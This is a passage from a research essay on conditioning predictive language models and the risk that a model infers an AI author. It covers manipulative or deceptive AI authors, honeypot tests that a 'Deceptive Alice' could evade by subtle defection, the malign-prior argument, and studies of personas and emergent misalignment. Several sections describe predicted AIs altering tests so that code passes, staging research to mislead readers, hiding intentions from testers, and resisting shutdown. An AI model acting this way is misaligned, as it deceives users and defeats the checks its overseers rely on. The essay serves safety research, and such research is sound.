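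They list several reasons for caution. The model was post-trained, which may have made it more likely to call itself an AI. When the same sentence came right after the title, the model completed it with "Sophia". The model may have recognized its own essay as AI text, or articles that name their author at the end may more often be written by AIs. They reproduced the sample on the same day but later got different outputs from the same prompt, so the model had probably changed.

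If the model did recognize its own essay, the risk grows with the length of the output, because the model conditions each new piece of text on what it has already written. In an invented example, an opening has a 10% probability of having an AI author, and each paragraph the model adds is 1.5 times as likely to come from an AI as from a human. After ten paragraphs the probability is 86%, although the user has supplied no new evidence. An ideal predictor that samples at temperature 1 would not drift like this on average, because its samples would include human-looking and AI-looking text in the right proportions. This does not hold when the model takes the most probable token at every step, as in the GPT-3.5 sample.

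In the extreme case, a model predicts that it wrote the text itself. Any output is then a correct prediction of its own output, so accuracy no longer constrains the text. Hubinger and colleagues expect this to happen if a model is better at recognizing its own text than at writing text it can't recognize. They expect developers to fix this for commercial reasons, as with models that only extend the prompt, but they see no such pressure to stop models from predicting other AI systems.

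The web is now full of chatbots' answers, which could lead base models trained on it to take on the role of a chatbot by default. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) tested this on OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, by tracking the probability it gave to completions of "As an AI language model, I don't have", a phrase typical of chatbots. The probability stayed flat during pretraining, contrary to the paper's prediction that it would rise, even though the training data contained the phrase. Of the cases in which the base model described itself as an AI in the first person, 74% came from prompts in which a story called for a chatbot.

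The base model could therefore write as a chatbot when the text called for one, but it did not usually predict that a chatbot was the author. A larger model with newer data might behave differently, since more than half of the growth in AI-written web text came after developers had collected this model's training data.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives similar evidence from inside larger models. The researchers found the direction in two post-trained models' internal activity that corresponds to the Assistant character, then pushed the matching base models along it. The base models tended to describe themselves as helpful kinds of humans. The paper concludes that models learn to link this character with being an AI during post-training. A base model may therefore attribute a calm, competent, helpful voice to a human professional, even if the assistant trained from it would attribute that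 voice to an AI.

*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that a post-trained model could tell its own text from that of humans and other models very accurately, even from a sentence or two. Earlier studies had found that base models can't identify their own text. The paper argues that the post-trained model is recognizing the Assistant's way of writing. But *Represented but misread* reports that models are weak and biased judges when asked directly whether a human or an AI wrote a text, and that post-training makes them worse at it. Two of the models in that study, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had written the AI messages themselves. A model's answer about authorship can therefore differ from its internal estimate, which matters more for how it continues a text.

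These experiments concern style and self-description. They provide only indirect evidence about whether a base model also assigns a higher probability to an AI author as the work in its prompt gets better, as the chess comparison implies.

### What follows from an AI author

An AI author is not necessarily hostile. A chess engine is built only to win the game, so a predictor that infers one as the author will try to predict strong moves. For a user who wants a proof like the one for 3-SAT, the best predictor may be one that infers a capable and honest research system. The outcome depends on which kind of AI system the predictor infers and what it has learned about that kind.

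Suppose a predictor assigns a 90% probability that a paper's opening was written by a careful AI research system that checks its proofs, 9% that it was written by a chatbot that makes up steps it can't justify, and 1% that it was written by an AI with hidden aims. About 9% of the sampled continuations will then contain made-up steps, even if the predictor could have found the real ones. It can learn such habits from the large amount of text that existing AI systems have written. Inferring an AI author can make the output worse, because the most accurate continuation of a bland chatbot essay is equally bland.

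The predictor has no record of how AI systems better than any in its training data behave. It has to extrapolate from weaker systems and from what people have written about future AI, which includes advertisements, novels and warnings that such a system might deliberately manipulate its readers. Unless developers change that material, the predicted system's character will depend on a mixture of evidence and speculation that nobody chose with that prediction in mind.

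Because of this uncertainty, Hubinger and colleagues considered it highly unsafe to have a model predict itself or another AI, including in the ordinary chatbot format, where the model continues the text after a label such as "AI:". Developers have since deliberately made the leading chatbots AI characters, so the model is meant to infer an AI author, and safety depends on what that character is like. The mathematics of 2026 has made it harder to condition a base model on a human author, because a sufficiently impressive theorem now suggests an AI wrote it unless something else in the prompt indicates otherwise.

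A predictor can also imitate a stronger system's aims without having its abilities, because aims are often easier to describe. For example, the training data might describe the strongest programming systems as sometimes altering a test when they can't get a program to pass it. A weak predictor that infers that such a system is the author can't write code as good as that system's, but it can easily alter a test. The user, who asked for exceptional code, gets ordinary code and a test that no longer detects the errors. If the predictor had inferred that the author was a competent human programmer, the code might have been just as good and the test intact.

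Hubinger and colleagues compare a predictor imitating a malign superintelligence to a person who tries to act exactly as one would. The person is no more intelligent than other people, but nobody should trust that person's advice. Hubinger and colleagues think hundreds of people doing this could be an existential risk. The predictor only has to understand that such a system could exist and what it might try to do. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and limited ability does limit the harm, since a reviewer will catch a clumsily altered test. The argument is stronger when the predictor is about as skilled as the people who check its work, or when it produces more than they have time to check.

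## Manipulative authors

The researchers who proposed conditioning were more worried about a *manipulative author* than about an AI author whose bad habits spoil code or a proof. A manipulative author is an imagined writer, usually a misaligned AI, who writes to influence whoever reads the prediction. This AI doesn't have to exist. If a model assigns the highest probability to such an AI being the source of a requested text, it outputs a prediction of what that AI would write, and the people who asked for the text may act on it.

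### How a request can favor a manipulator

Suppose a user asks for a textbook from a world that has done decades of careful alignment research. Our world seems unlikely to do that, so the model has to find the least improbable history in which such a textbook exists. One candidate is a history in which a misaligned AI has secretly taken control. The AI suspects that somebody elsewhere may be predicting its world, and it can guess what they would ask for. It writes the textbook, includes advice that serves its own goals, and arranges favorable reviews and press coverage. Decades of careful research are rare, but this AI could stage them at any time, so the textbook is more probable if the AI exists. Conditioning on the textbook therefore raises the probability of the AI.

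In *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models*, Lucassen and Hubinger tell this story as a villain's monologue. The AI has won control of all the galaxies, so it gives up very little by having humans spend a thousand years on fake alignment research. It decides to do this because someone in a world without the AI may copy the resulting code.

They name three possible motives. The AI may believe that it could be inside a prediction, even if its surroundings look real. It may accept evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents far away will choose, so the agent should choose as it would like all of them to. Or it may reason as in the *counterfactual mugging*, a thought experiment in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails, the predictor asks a player for $100. On heads, it pays the player $10,000 if it predicted that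 the player would have paid on tails. Just as a player who pays accepts a loss on tails for the sake of a gain on heads, an AI that controls one world might give up a little there to gain influence in worlds where nobody built it.

Hubinger and colleagues don't expect every malign AI to care about this. Their argument only requires that some would and that the model takes this into account. They also think the AI's task is easy, since it only has to publish research that would mislead the people who ask for it. When a user asks the model to predict further ahead, the predicted world probably contains more powerful AIs, so a less improbable request is enough to make one of them the likely author.

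A model can predict text by a malign superintelligence without having seen any. Hubinger and colleagues expect the probability of such an author to rise whenever a user asks for something humans are unlikely to produce, so models should start predicting malign superintelligences before any exist. The probability rises only if a manipulator is more likely than an ordinary world to produce the requested text.

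### A post from 2050

The alignment researcher John Wentworth described a version of this problem that arises from the date in the prompt alone. Someone might prompt a model for one of Wentworth's posts from 2050. If the model predicts that an AI will take over the world before then, it will also predict that the text under Wentworth's name comes from that AI. It will then output what a far superhuman AI would write while posing as Wentworth, presumably to get the reader to help it take over.

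The request doesn't have to mention any great achievement. If a model assigns a 3% chance per year to an AI takeover (an invented figure), the chance that one has happened is 3% after one year and 52% after 24 years. Asking for a post from next year is therefore much safer than asking for one from 2050, but the post would contain much less new research.

According to Wentworth, useful requests have to fall in a window between two kinds of failure. A model that generalizes too little will produce more of what Wentworth has already written, while one that generalizes too well will correctly predict the takeover and write as the AI. Wentworth says we don't know how wide the window is or whether it is wide enough to be useful.

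Asking the model to assume that there is no takeover has limits too. If the model gives humanity a 1 in 32 chance of getting through safely, conditioning on success takes 5 bits, and some of the successful futures may be fairly ordinary. If the chance is one in a million, it takes 20 bits, and in most futures without a takeover, something very strange prevented it, such as an asteroid or an alien intervention. Almost none of these futures contain researchers working undisturbed for decades, and after an asteroid strike there may be no posts at all. Wentworth concludes that predicting human research can provide only a limited number of bits, so it works best if humanity was already close to succeeding. Wentworth would still try it, starting with dates in the near future, if powerful AI were about to arrive and nobody had a better plan.

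### The simulation-risk formula

Lucassen and Hubinger put numbers on the first version of the argument. They call a world *natural* if it contains no manipulative AI. Let *n* be the model's prior probability that the predicted world is natural, and let *c* be the probability that the condition comes about in a natural world. They assume that a manipulative AI would always meet the condition. The two explanations then have the weights *nc* and 1 − *n*, and Bayes' rule gives

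$$P(\text{natural} \mid \text{condition}) = \frac{nc}{nc + 1 - n}$$

Suppose the model initially assigns a probability of 0.999 to there being no manipulator (*n* = 0.999), so that of 100,000 possible worlds, 99,900 are natural and 100 contain a manipulator. If *c* is 0.1, the condition holds in 9,990 natural worlds and all 100 manipulated ones, and the prediction comes from a natural world 99% of the time. If *c* is 0.001, the condition holds in about 100 worlds of each kind, and the probability of a natural world falls to 50%. If *c* is 0.00001, the condition holds in only about one natural world and all 100 manipulated ones, and the probability falls to 1%.

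The formula covers only an AI that is there from the beginning. Lucassen and Hubinger note that a long prediction adds the risk that somebody builds a misaligned AI during the predicted years. This risk would be the main danger of requesting a thousand years of history with few other conditions, and it accounts for nearly all the danger in Wentworth's version.

### Anticipating the request

The formula depends heavily on the assumption that the AI always meets the condition. Jermyn's objection was that it would have to guess the condition first. If it succeeds with probability *s*, the formula becomes

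$$P(\text{natural} \mid \text{condition}) = \frac{nc}{nc + (1-n)s}$$

With *n* still at 0.999, the probability of a natural world is:

| Natural probability of the condition, *c* | *s* = 1 | *s* = 0.01 | *s* = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 0.00001 | 1% | 50% | 99% |

For a condition with a natural probability of one in a thousand, reducing *s* from 1 to 0.01 raises the probability of a natural world from 50% back to 99%.

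A good estimate of *s* has to include the chance that the AI wants to stage anything, the chance that it anticipates the request, and the chance that it can carry out the plan. An AI that controls a whole world probably can carry it out. How likely it is to anticipate the request depends on the request. It is easy to foresee that people worried about AI would ask for a solution to alignment, and the AI doesn't have to match the exact wording of the prompt. It can also prepare for many requests at once, unless they are mutually exclusive.

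The motive is much harder to judge. An AI that has conquered its world may have no interest in worlds it can't observe. But *s* is an average over everything the model considers possible, so a small probability of a determined manipulator can dominate it. If the model assigns 90% probability to no such AI bothering and 10% to one that would meet any condition, *s* is about 0.1. For *s* to be as low as 0.01, the model must assign about 99% probability to no such AI bothering. For a request as predictable as a solution to alignment, anything from 0.01 to nearly 1 is defensible, and a much lower estimate would need a strong argument that the motive is almost never present. Lucassen and Hubinger also raise the possibility that a friendly AI would try to get into the prediction, in which case some staged research would be good, but they leave open whether this helps enough to matter.

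Wentworth's example depends just as much on *s*. Suppose the chance of a takeover by 2050 is 52% and half of the natural worlds still contain new posts by Wentworth. A requested post would then come from a natural world 32% of the time if every AI-controlled world also contained new posts, and 98% of the time if one in a hundred did. An AI that already runs the world has little reason to keep publishing posts in a dead researcher's name unless it expects someone to predict them.

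### A floor on usable conditions

A user who wants the prediction to come from a natural world with a probability of at least *t* can rearrange the formula to find how improbable a condition may be:

$$c \ge \frac{t}{1-t} \times \frac{1-n}{n} \times s$$

With *n* at 0.999 and *s* at 1, a 50% chance requires a condition with a natural probability of at least 0.001, and a 99% chance requires about 0.1. A condition with probability 0.1 provides only 3.3 bits, very little if the goal is decades of research. Lowering *s* to 0.01 would add 6.6 bits.

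Hubinger and colleagues call this limit a floor. A user can condition on events that would slow AI development, but no condition about the future can make it less likely that a malign superintelligence already exists, provided it can fake whatever the user asks to see. They say that if the condition is less probable than that AI, the user should expect the AI's output. The two are equally probable when *t* in the formula is about one half. They think the floor could be quite high by the time anyone has a powerful enough predictor, because a model may be unable to determine what other AI companies have already built.

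The formula uses the model's own probabilities, which a user may guess wrong. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of conditioning on a nuclear war. If the user thinks the war has a probability of 1%, the formula with *n* at 0.999 and *s* at 1 gives a 91% chance of a natural world. If the model has a detailed account of international politics and assigns the war a probability of 0.001%, the actual chance of a natural world is 1%. Asking the model for its probabilities should help when it predicts the future, but this may be much harder to do for alternative versions of the present.

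Lucassen and Hubinger use the same inequality to decide when a request is not worth making, with *t* as the chance that some other strategy would succeed. If that chance is 10%, the condition's natural probability must be at least about one in 9,000. They don't recommend going near this limit, where the risk cancels the entire benefit.

The risk grows with the number of samples. If each has an independent 1% chance of coming from a manipulator, there is a 63% chance that at least one out of 100 does. However, the model may predict with near certainty whether manipulators exist in the predicted worlds, even if its users are uncertain. The samples are then either all safe or all unsafe, and taking more of them hardly changes the overall risk. Lucassen and Hubinger point out that a manipulator would want to prevent this by leaving no trace of itself on the internet. This would keep the model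 uncertain, making the samples less correlated and a long series of them more dangerous.

### Safe only if already safe

Hubinger and colleagues raise a serious objection to their own proposal. If misaligned AIs are unlikely to exist in the future, predicting that future is safe, but humanity was probably going to be fine anyway. If such AIs are likely, the prediction will probably include them. Unless this problem can be avoided, they say, conditioning does not lower the overall risk from AI.

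Lucassen and Hubinger's comparison between asking for a plan's results and carrying out the plan suggests a partial answer. Suppose the plan would succeed in the real world with probability *c*. Asking the model for research from a world where it succeeded works with the probability in their original formula, provided a natural world always yields a usable answer and a manipulated one always means disaster. Asking is better than acting when

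$$c < 2 - \frac{1}{n}$$

When *n* is 0.999, this holds for almost any plan. A plan with a 10% chance of really succeeding gives a usable prediction 99% of the time. When *n* is 0.6, asking is better only for plans with less than a one in three chance, and at 0.5 or below it is never better. In 2022, Lucassen and Hubinger thought *n* was probably still high enough to favor asking, unless someone had a really good plan or had to use training data recent enough to push *n* below 0.5.

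If the real world is still free of manipulators, the prediction can succeed where reality would probably fail. This is because *n* measures whether a manipulator is already present in the predicted world, while *c* measures whether people would solve the problem, and a world can be safe today but have poor prospects. The objection is strongest when the prediction covers the years in which somebody might build a dangerous AI, since the model then has to predict the outcome that worries the user. A request for work dated today avoids those years, but *c* is smaller because a breakthrough is less likely today than in thirty years.

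### Deceptive Alice

In *Conditioning Generative Models*, the manipulator is the interviewee. Jermyn calls her Deceptive Alice and describes her as an AI that wants to make paperclips and plays along until it can turn everything into them.

Proofs don't distinguish a misaligned Alice from an honest researcher, so Jermyn tests her with a honeypot, a tempting opportunity that only a misaligned AI would take. The prompt describes a world in which humans have promised to cooperate with any superhuman AI. Once an AI passes a set benchmark, an automatic system gives it control of all military hardware and factories, which would do great harm to humanity. An aligned Alice should refuse because she wouldn't want to cause that harm, while a misaligned one should accept. The user then samples what other people in the predicted world observe to see whether Alice has taken over.

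Alice might notice that an offer of unconditional surrender is improbable and infer that somebody is testing her. She might also have committed in advance to refusing such offers, so that users would not screen her out. Jermyn therefore rewrites the story so that only one country makes the offer, in return for help in a war it is desperate to win. The final version specifies only that an AI in that world has some opportunity to gain power by harming people, and the model fills in the most probable details.

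None of these versions catches a Deceptive Alice who avoids open takeovers. She could steer human culture toward making paperclips over a million years, with every step looking like a free human choice, or wait for some rare news event before acting. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance of talking to a deceptive AI and half of all deceptive AIs would refuse the offer. After a refusal, the chance is still about 5%. Jermyn calls subtle defection the core problem and expects honeypots to stop only the obvious kind. A commenter added that one can't safely check a subtle manipulator's text for manipulation, because anyone who reads it is exposed to the manipulation.

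### Data from a simulation

In a more radical version of the worry, the manipulator is outside the predicted world. A predictive model estimates what will come next in a stream of data. If it assigns some probability to the stream coming from a simulation, its predictions also depend on what the people or AIs running the simulation will do. Hubinger and colleagues call this *anthropic capture*. A future AI could run many simulations of the model's situation so that the model, unable to distinguish them from the real one, makes predictions that suit the AI.

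*“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (Matolcsi, 2024) tells a story in which humanity asks an honest oracle whether the president would later approve of going to war with an alien civilization or of giving in to its demands. The ordinary evidence favors war. But the oracle reasons that simulations of such a decisive moment take few resources and might outnumber the real one millions to one, so it is probably in a simulation. It also concludes that the simulators probably have values closer to the aliens' and would show the president approving of surrender. It therefore predicts that the president would approve of surrender, and humanity gives up its territory.

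The oracle predicts whatever is most likely to be right across all the situations it might be in. Matolcsi argues that the mistake is basing decisions on those probabilities. A choice in the real world affects far more than a choice in a brief simulation, so the real case should count for much more even if it is improbable. Matolcsi concedes that probably none of this matters in practice in the intermediate term.

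Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* summarizes the usual form of the argument, which goes back to Christiano. The argument concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives a program of *k* bits a weight of 2⁻ᵏ. A program ten bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight. Some short programs describe universes in which intelligent beings might evolve. If those beings care about other universes, they could reproduce the data that someone in one of them is trying to predict, then change it at a decisive moment.

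Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply that this explanation is too long to get much weight. The simulators would have to pick our world from all the important worlds they could influence, and then pick the exact place in it where the data come from. A program that describes such worlds and directly picks ours needs the same information but no simulators. They add that if the simulators made the explanation simpler, we should also believe that something like Descartes' demon is deceiving us.

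In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025), formerly a skeptic, says the argument isn't obviously flawed. Simple laws of physics might produce intelligent beings without the program having to define intelligence, and those beings would look only at worlds that contain decision makers. Most of the universe is dust and stars, so ignoring those parts saves much of the description needed to locate us. The dispute is therefore over whether it takes a shorter program to describe "an important world" directly or to describe a universe whose inhabitants would look for one. Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, adds that a civilization could run a trillion simulations, each with about the same weight as the real world, which together would offset about 40 bits of extra description.

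Wyeth still lists many requirements for such manipulation. The simulators' universe has to be simple, produce intelligent life fairly early and have enormous computing power, and its inhabitants have to care a great deal about universes they can't reach. The simulators' hypothesis also loses weight whenever an important moment passes without interference. Wyeth guesses that the method is probably not malign in practice.

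A further obstacle is that no computer can run the ideal method. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that beings inside a computable universe therefore can't run it either, or exactly simulate anyone who does, so it is unclear how they could find their targets. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, presents the approach as an attempt to meet two plausible computability requirements for a universal predictor, and uses an extension of an argument by Hilary Putnam to show that the attempt fails. Any real model can at most approximate the ideal, and the malign prior argument may not carry over to the approximation.

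For a trained language model, the worry depends on what it has learned about the source of its data. Hubinger and colleagues are less concerned if the model has learned to expect text from the actual collection process, since a simulated website elsewhere would then be irrelevant. They are more concerned if it treats the source as unknown and considers any data stream that fits. Training doesn't reward a model for using capacity on the simulation hypothesis, but a very general search for explanations might include it anyway. When someone raised the malign-prior argument in a discussion of Jermyn's post, another reader replied that a language model's prior comes from its training data, so there was no reason to expect it to favor short programs.

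If a model takes the simulation hypothesis seriously, the probability it assigns to that hypothesis sets another floor on how improbable a condition can be. A condition that relies on a lucky random number, for example, may suggest a simulation, because a simulator can choose the number. Predicting an earlier period would lower the probability that a superintelligence already exists, but not the probability of a simulation. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that any condition can solve this, since a simulation could contain whatever the user conditions on. Lucassen and Hubinger assume for their formula that the model never considers the possibility of a simulation.

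### Ability and computation

A predictor can write a clever manipulation only if it can work one out. Cohen and Hutter use this point against the idea that a model might come to see itself as the AI in a story about an AI takeover. A human novelist can describe the takeover in general terms but doesn't know how to take over the real world, so an accurate imitation of the novelist doesn't contain a working plan. They compare the situation to connecting a character's actions to the internet while writing the story, which wouldn't make the character any more capable.

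This is a good argument when the predicted author is a human writing about a superintelligence. If the predicted author is the superintelligence itself, the limit is the model's own ability, which may be above human level. Even a weak model can do harm by imitating such an author, as in Hubinger and colleagues' comparison with a human imitator. A persuasive but wrong safety proposal may be enough, and writing one is usually easier than solving the problem. The limit also applies to the research the user wants. A model that can't devise a brilliant manipulation may not be able to devise a brilliant solution either, so the objection is weakest for users who want the most advanced research.

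Another objection is that no computer could simulate two thousand years of a world's history. A reader of *Conditioning Generative Models* called the idea science fiction and pointed out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, doesn't simulate how they fold. The reader expected a superhuman model to work more like a forecaster who compares many partial accounts of the world. Jermyn agreed that the model needn't simulate everything. It only has to predict observations as if they came from a simulation, perhaps modeling how people think in detail and physical objects only roughly.

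This reply leaves the manipulation argument intact, because a model can recognize a likely forger without simulating the forger's life. It needs only a rough idea of what sort of author would produce the text and what that author would want. But the reply weakens the case for the benefits, because a general idea that a textbook comes after two thousand years of research doesn't supply the research. The reader also asked why such a prompt would be any safer than asking the model for the textbook directly. Jermyn answered that a model that only predicts text need not answer a direct question truthfully. This explains why a scenario is needed but doesn't show that the scenario is safe.

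### Is imitation safe?

Cohen and Hutter also argue more broadly that advanced imitation of humans would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would be a very poor imitator, because it would be easy to tell apart from a human. Training pushes a model toward being indistinguishable from humans, which they consider a safe target. They therefore want very careful arguments from anyone who claims that imitation leads to disaster.

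When Grilo (2024) posted the paper on a forum, Matthew Barnett objected that no human has ever been able to take over the world, so we have no data on what people would do with such power and can't infer from history that an accurate imitator would refrain. Grilo answered that most people have little desire for unlimited wealth or power and usually gain power gradually, and that a good imitator would share these traits. Barnett thought many people would take enormous wealth without others' consent if they could. He still agreed that imitation is probably safe, but his reason was that imitators are unlikely to become extremely powerful. Geoffrey Miller added that some people do want humanity to die out, and a model could imitate them.

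This debate is mostly about a model that imitates ordinary human behavior. Conditioning on an improbable text can instead select the rare situations in which imitation is least safe. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022) showed earlier that if an event would be unlikely with the human in charge, its probability with the imitator in charge also has an upper limit. The imitator can ask the human what to do, but needs to do so less and less often. Suppose this limit is one in a million for some dangerous output. If a user then selects only texts that meet a condition with a probability of one in 100,000, the limit for those texts rises to 10%.

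Cohen and Hutter ask why a model would attribute its data to a superintelligence when humans on Earth produced it. This is a strong reply if the data is purely human and the prompts are ordinary. It is weaker if the model is trained on today's web, where AI systems have written or revised about a quarter of the pages, and the prompt asks for work no human has done. A model can correctly infer that humans wrote most of its training text and still consider an AI the most likely author of one extraordinary document.

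Cohen and Hutter consider long-term planning by agents trained through reinforcement learning much more dangerous than imitation. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) states that all leading language models are now agents of this type, with a penalty for departing too far from a purely predictive base model. It shows that this penalty doesn't reliably restrain an advanced agent if the base model is a Bayesian predictor. The argument that imitation is safe therefore applies much better to base models than to the products most people use.

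## Whether trained language models behave like the ideal predictor

The estimates of the likely author assume a predictor that weighs explanations by Bayes' rule. A trained network only approximates this predictor, and training constrains the approximation least on improbable opening text, which is what a user needs for superhuman output.

### Why training says little about rare openings

Let *P*(*x*) be the frequency of an opening *x* in the training data, *P*(· | *x*) the real distribution of its continuations, and *Q*(· | *x*) the model's. The average loss is

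$$L = \sum_x P(x)\,\Big[H(x) + D\big(P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,Q(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

*H*(*x*) is uncertainty that no model can remove. *D*, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the penalty for wrong probabilities, and it is zero only when *Q* matches *P*. The average loss weights each opening's penalty by how often the opening occurs. Suppose an opening starts one document in a billion, and the model continues it so badly that the penalty is 1,000 bits for each such document. This raises the average loss by a millionth of a bit per document. If the opening never occurs in the data, the loss doesn't depend on how the model continues it.

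Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that if we know only that a model learned to predict, we can't safely use it for anything, because its behavior on unfamiliar inputs could be arbitrary. When they describe the model as a predictor that infers hidden states, they are guessing how it generalizes.

There is some reason to expect the guess to be roughly right. A network doesn't store a separate answer for every opening, so it has to reuse what it learned from common ones. Estimating the author helps with nearly every document. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a *persona* as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, and notes that inferring them can make the speaker's text easier to predict. A network that has done this for billions of ordinary documents may also do it for an extraordinary one, or it may have learned simpler rules that work almost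 as well on ordinary text.

Suppose a model is given the opening of a paper by "the most accomplished physicist of the 2040s" and has to continue it. A model that infers the author should change everything such a person would do differently, including the choice of problem and the care taken over each step. A model that matches style will write ordinary physics with the vocabulary and layout of an important paper. A post-trained model might instead write what its usual assistant character would write for anyone, at the usual quality. One model can do all three to different degrees, so experiments have to measure how much it does each.

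### Asking an assistant to be an expert

If naming an expert changes which author a model infers, and the model has ability it was not already using, its answers should become more accurate. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested this in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, using six post-trained models and twelve character descriptions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a description to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a model correctly gave the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice as 35/36, but miscounted the outcomes when told to be a mathematics expert.

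Another language model graded the open-ended answers out of ten. Scores rose by 0.65 for extracting information from a text and by 0.60 for science questions, but fell by 0.65 for coding. Hu and colleagues think the science expert added no knowledge and only led the model to structure its answers in a way that the grader scored higher.

The descriptions still affected the models' behavior. A "Safety Monitor" description raised their refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9%, a change that style matching alone doesn't explain well. But for two models that had learned from a stronger model's written reasoning, every description improved scores in reasoning, coding and science, whatever the expert's field. Hu and colleagues conclude that any long, structured prompt triggered the reasoning these models had learned. If the models had been inferring an author, describing a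 writing expert should have helped less with code than describing a programmer.

*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) found much the same with 38 expert roles and 1,140 questions. Overall quality hardly changed. The answers seemed more expert and were better structured, but they were harder to read. Roles helped most with advice, as in medicine and psychology. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) compares the same tasks with and without a role, tracking both the depth of expert content and real-world details that nothing in the task supports. Such details are a serious problem in research, since a forger would write text that sounds more expert and contains more invented facts.

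These studies can't show how a base model, which may imitate a mediocre author by default, would respond. They are evidence against the idea that a grander title will make an assistant perform better than its usual best.

### A character from another century

Better evidence for inference about the author comes from cases where a model changes in ways that its new training data don't cover. In an experiment that Marks and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then also said that the United States had 38 states, the correct number in the 1880s. If the model were only matching style, we would expect old-fashioned words, and if it were a fixed assistant, we would expect it to pick up a quirk about birds. The wrong number of states makes sense if training changed the model's estimate of when the speaker lived.

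Marks and colleagues explain such results by asking what sort of character would give the trained answer to the question. The training example then works like an observation of that character. In an invented example, suppose a model initially assigns a probability of one in 10,000 that its speaker lives in the nineteenth century, and each archaic name is ten times as likely from such a speaker as from a modern one. If the names are independent evidence, five of them raise the probability to 91%.

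Prompts achieved less in the experiments with dates, where models often named the year they had been told but kept using verb tenses that fit their own present. Training on many examples may change the inferred speaker more thoroughly than one sentence in a prompt does, but the experiments used different models and measures, so they don't settle the question.

A related finding is *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained to write insecure code also expresses a wish to harm people or take over the world. A speaker who secretly puts security holes into a program is probably malicious or incompetent, and either trait would affect other answers. Marks and colleagues report a test of this explanation in which the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. Training on the same code then no longer makes the model broadly misaligned. Writing insecure code on request is evidence of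 following instructions rather than of malice. If the model only copied the surface of its answers, we wouldn't expect this difference.

In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026), Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues searched automatically for such effects. They trained a small model on sets of about 150 questions and answers and kept 6,575 sets that increased one of eight behaviors, such as answering as if it were the nineteenth century. They then trained five other models on every set. Of the nineteenth-century sets, 85% raised that behavior above its normal rate in all five models, compared with 72% of all the sets. So the inference, if it is one, depends largely on the data, not on one network's peculiarities. But the effects were often modest, some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training, and a deliberate search can't show how often ordinary data have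 such effects.

People are poor at predicting which behaviors a training set will induce. Machine-learning researchers who saw samples from 64 of the sets correctly named an induced behavior in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for random guessing. A GPT-5.6 model scored 86%, mostly by naming the intended behavior and otherwise by answering "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the sets also induced. Ye and colleagues suggest that resisting shutdown was common for a mundane reason. Training on almost any of the sets made the model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which the original model often answered with a standard disclaimer. Someone who chooses a condition to make a model act like a careful researcher may be just as wrong about the condition's other effects.

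Evidence from inside the networks suggests that the models learned characters in pretraining. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) points out that this view requires the base model to already have the ingredients of whatever character a post-trained model displays. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions for character traits from early checkpoints of a base model. Adding these directions to the finished assistant's internal activity still changed how strongly it showed those traits.

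Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did something similar for misaligned characters in four open models. Strengthening a single feature caused a well-behaved model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and steering such features in misaligned models brought their behavior back close to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

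Language models seem to take details as well as traits from fiction. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". They think it very unlikely that training encouraged this goal, which is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI. The phrase implied an AI with a secret goal, and the model supplied the one that such AIs usually have in its training data. A model conditioned on text that implies an AI more capable than any in its training data might fill in stock details in the same way.

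### Where the inferred character falls short

An inferred character should show up in every answer where its traits are relevant. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that misalignment is more local than this. They collected 822 prompts that a model could answer harmfully and measured how far each prompt's representation in the original model lay from the center of the harmful training data. After training, the closer prompts drew more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Models simply told to be evil showed no such pattern, and the researchers conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of character.

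That conclusion may be too strong, since a good reasoner could also infer that a speaker is untrustworthy only on certain topics. Another of their results is harder to explain as inference about a person. When they rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content, misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. Harmful content should be about equally strong evidence of the writer's motives in either format, so the network must also be responding to how closely a question resembles its training examples.

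Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or flattering answers in one field and measured how often they did so in others. They converted each rate to the corresponding point on a bell curve. For a given pair of fields, the models' converted rates fell close to a single straight line, despite differences in size, design and training settings. The line accounted for at least 90% of the variation in all 14 pairs in the main comparison.

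An ideal predictor would also draw similar conclusions from similar data, but its conclusions would not depend on which layers were trained. Unsafe advice spread much less from medicine to home repairs when the researchers trained only the last three layers than when they trained only the first three (the slope of the line was 0.37 versus 0.63). Flattery, by contrast, spread almost completely in both cases. A developer who trains a model on a condition can therefore change what it infers from the same data by training different layers.

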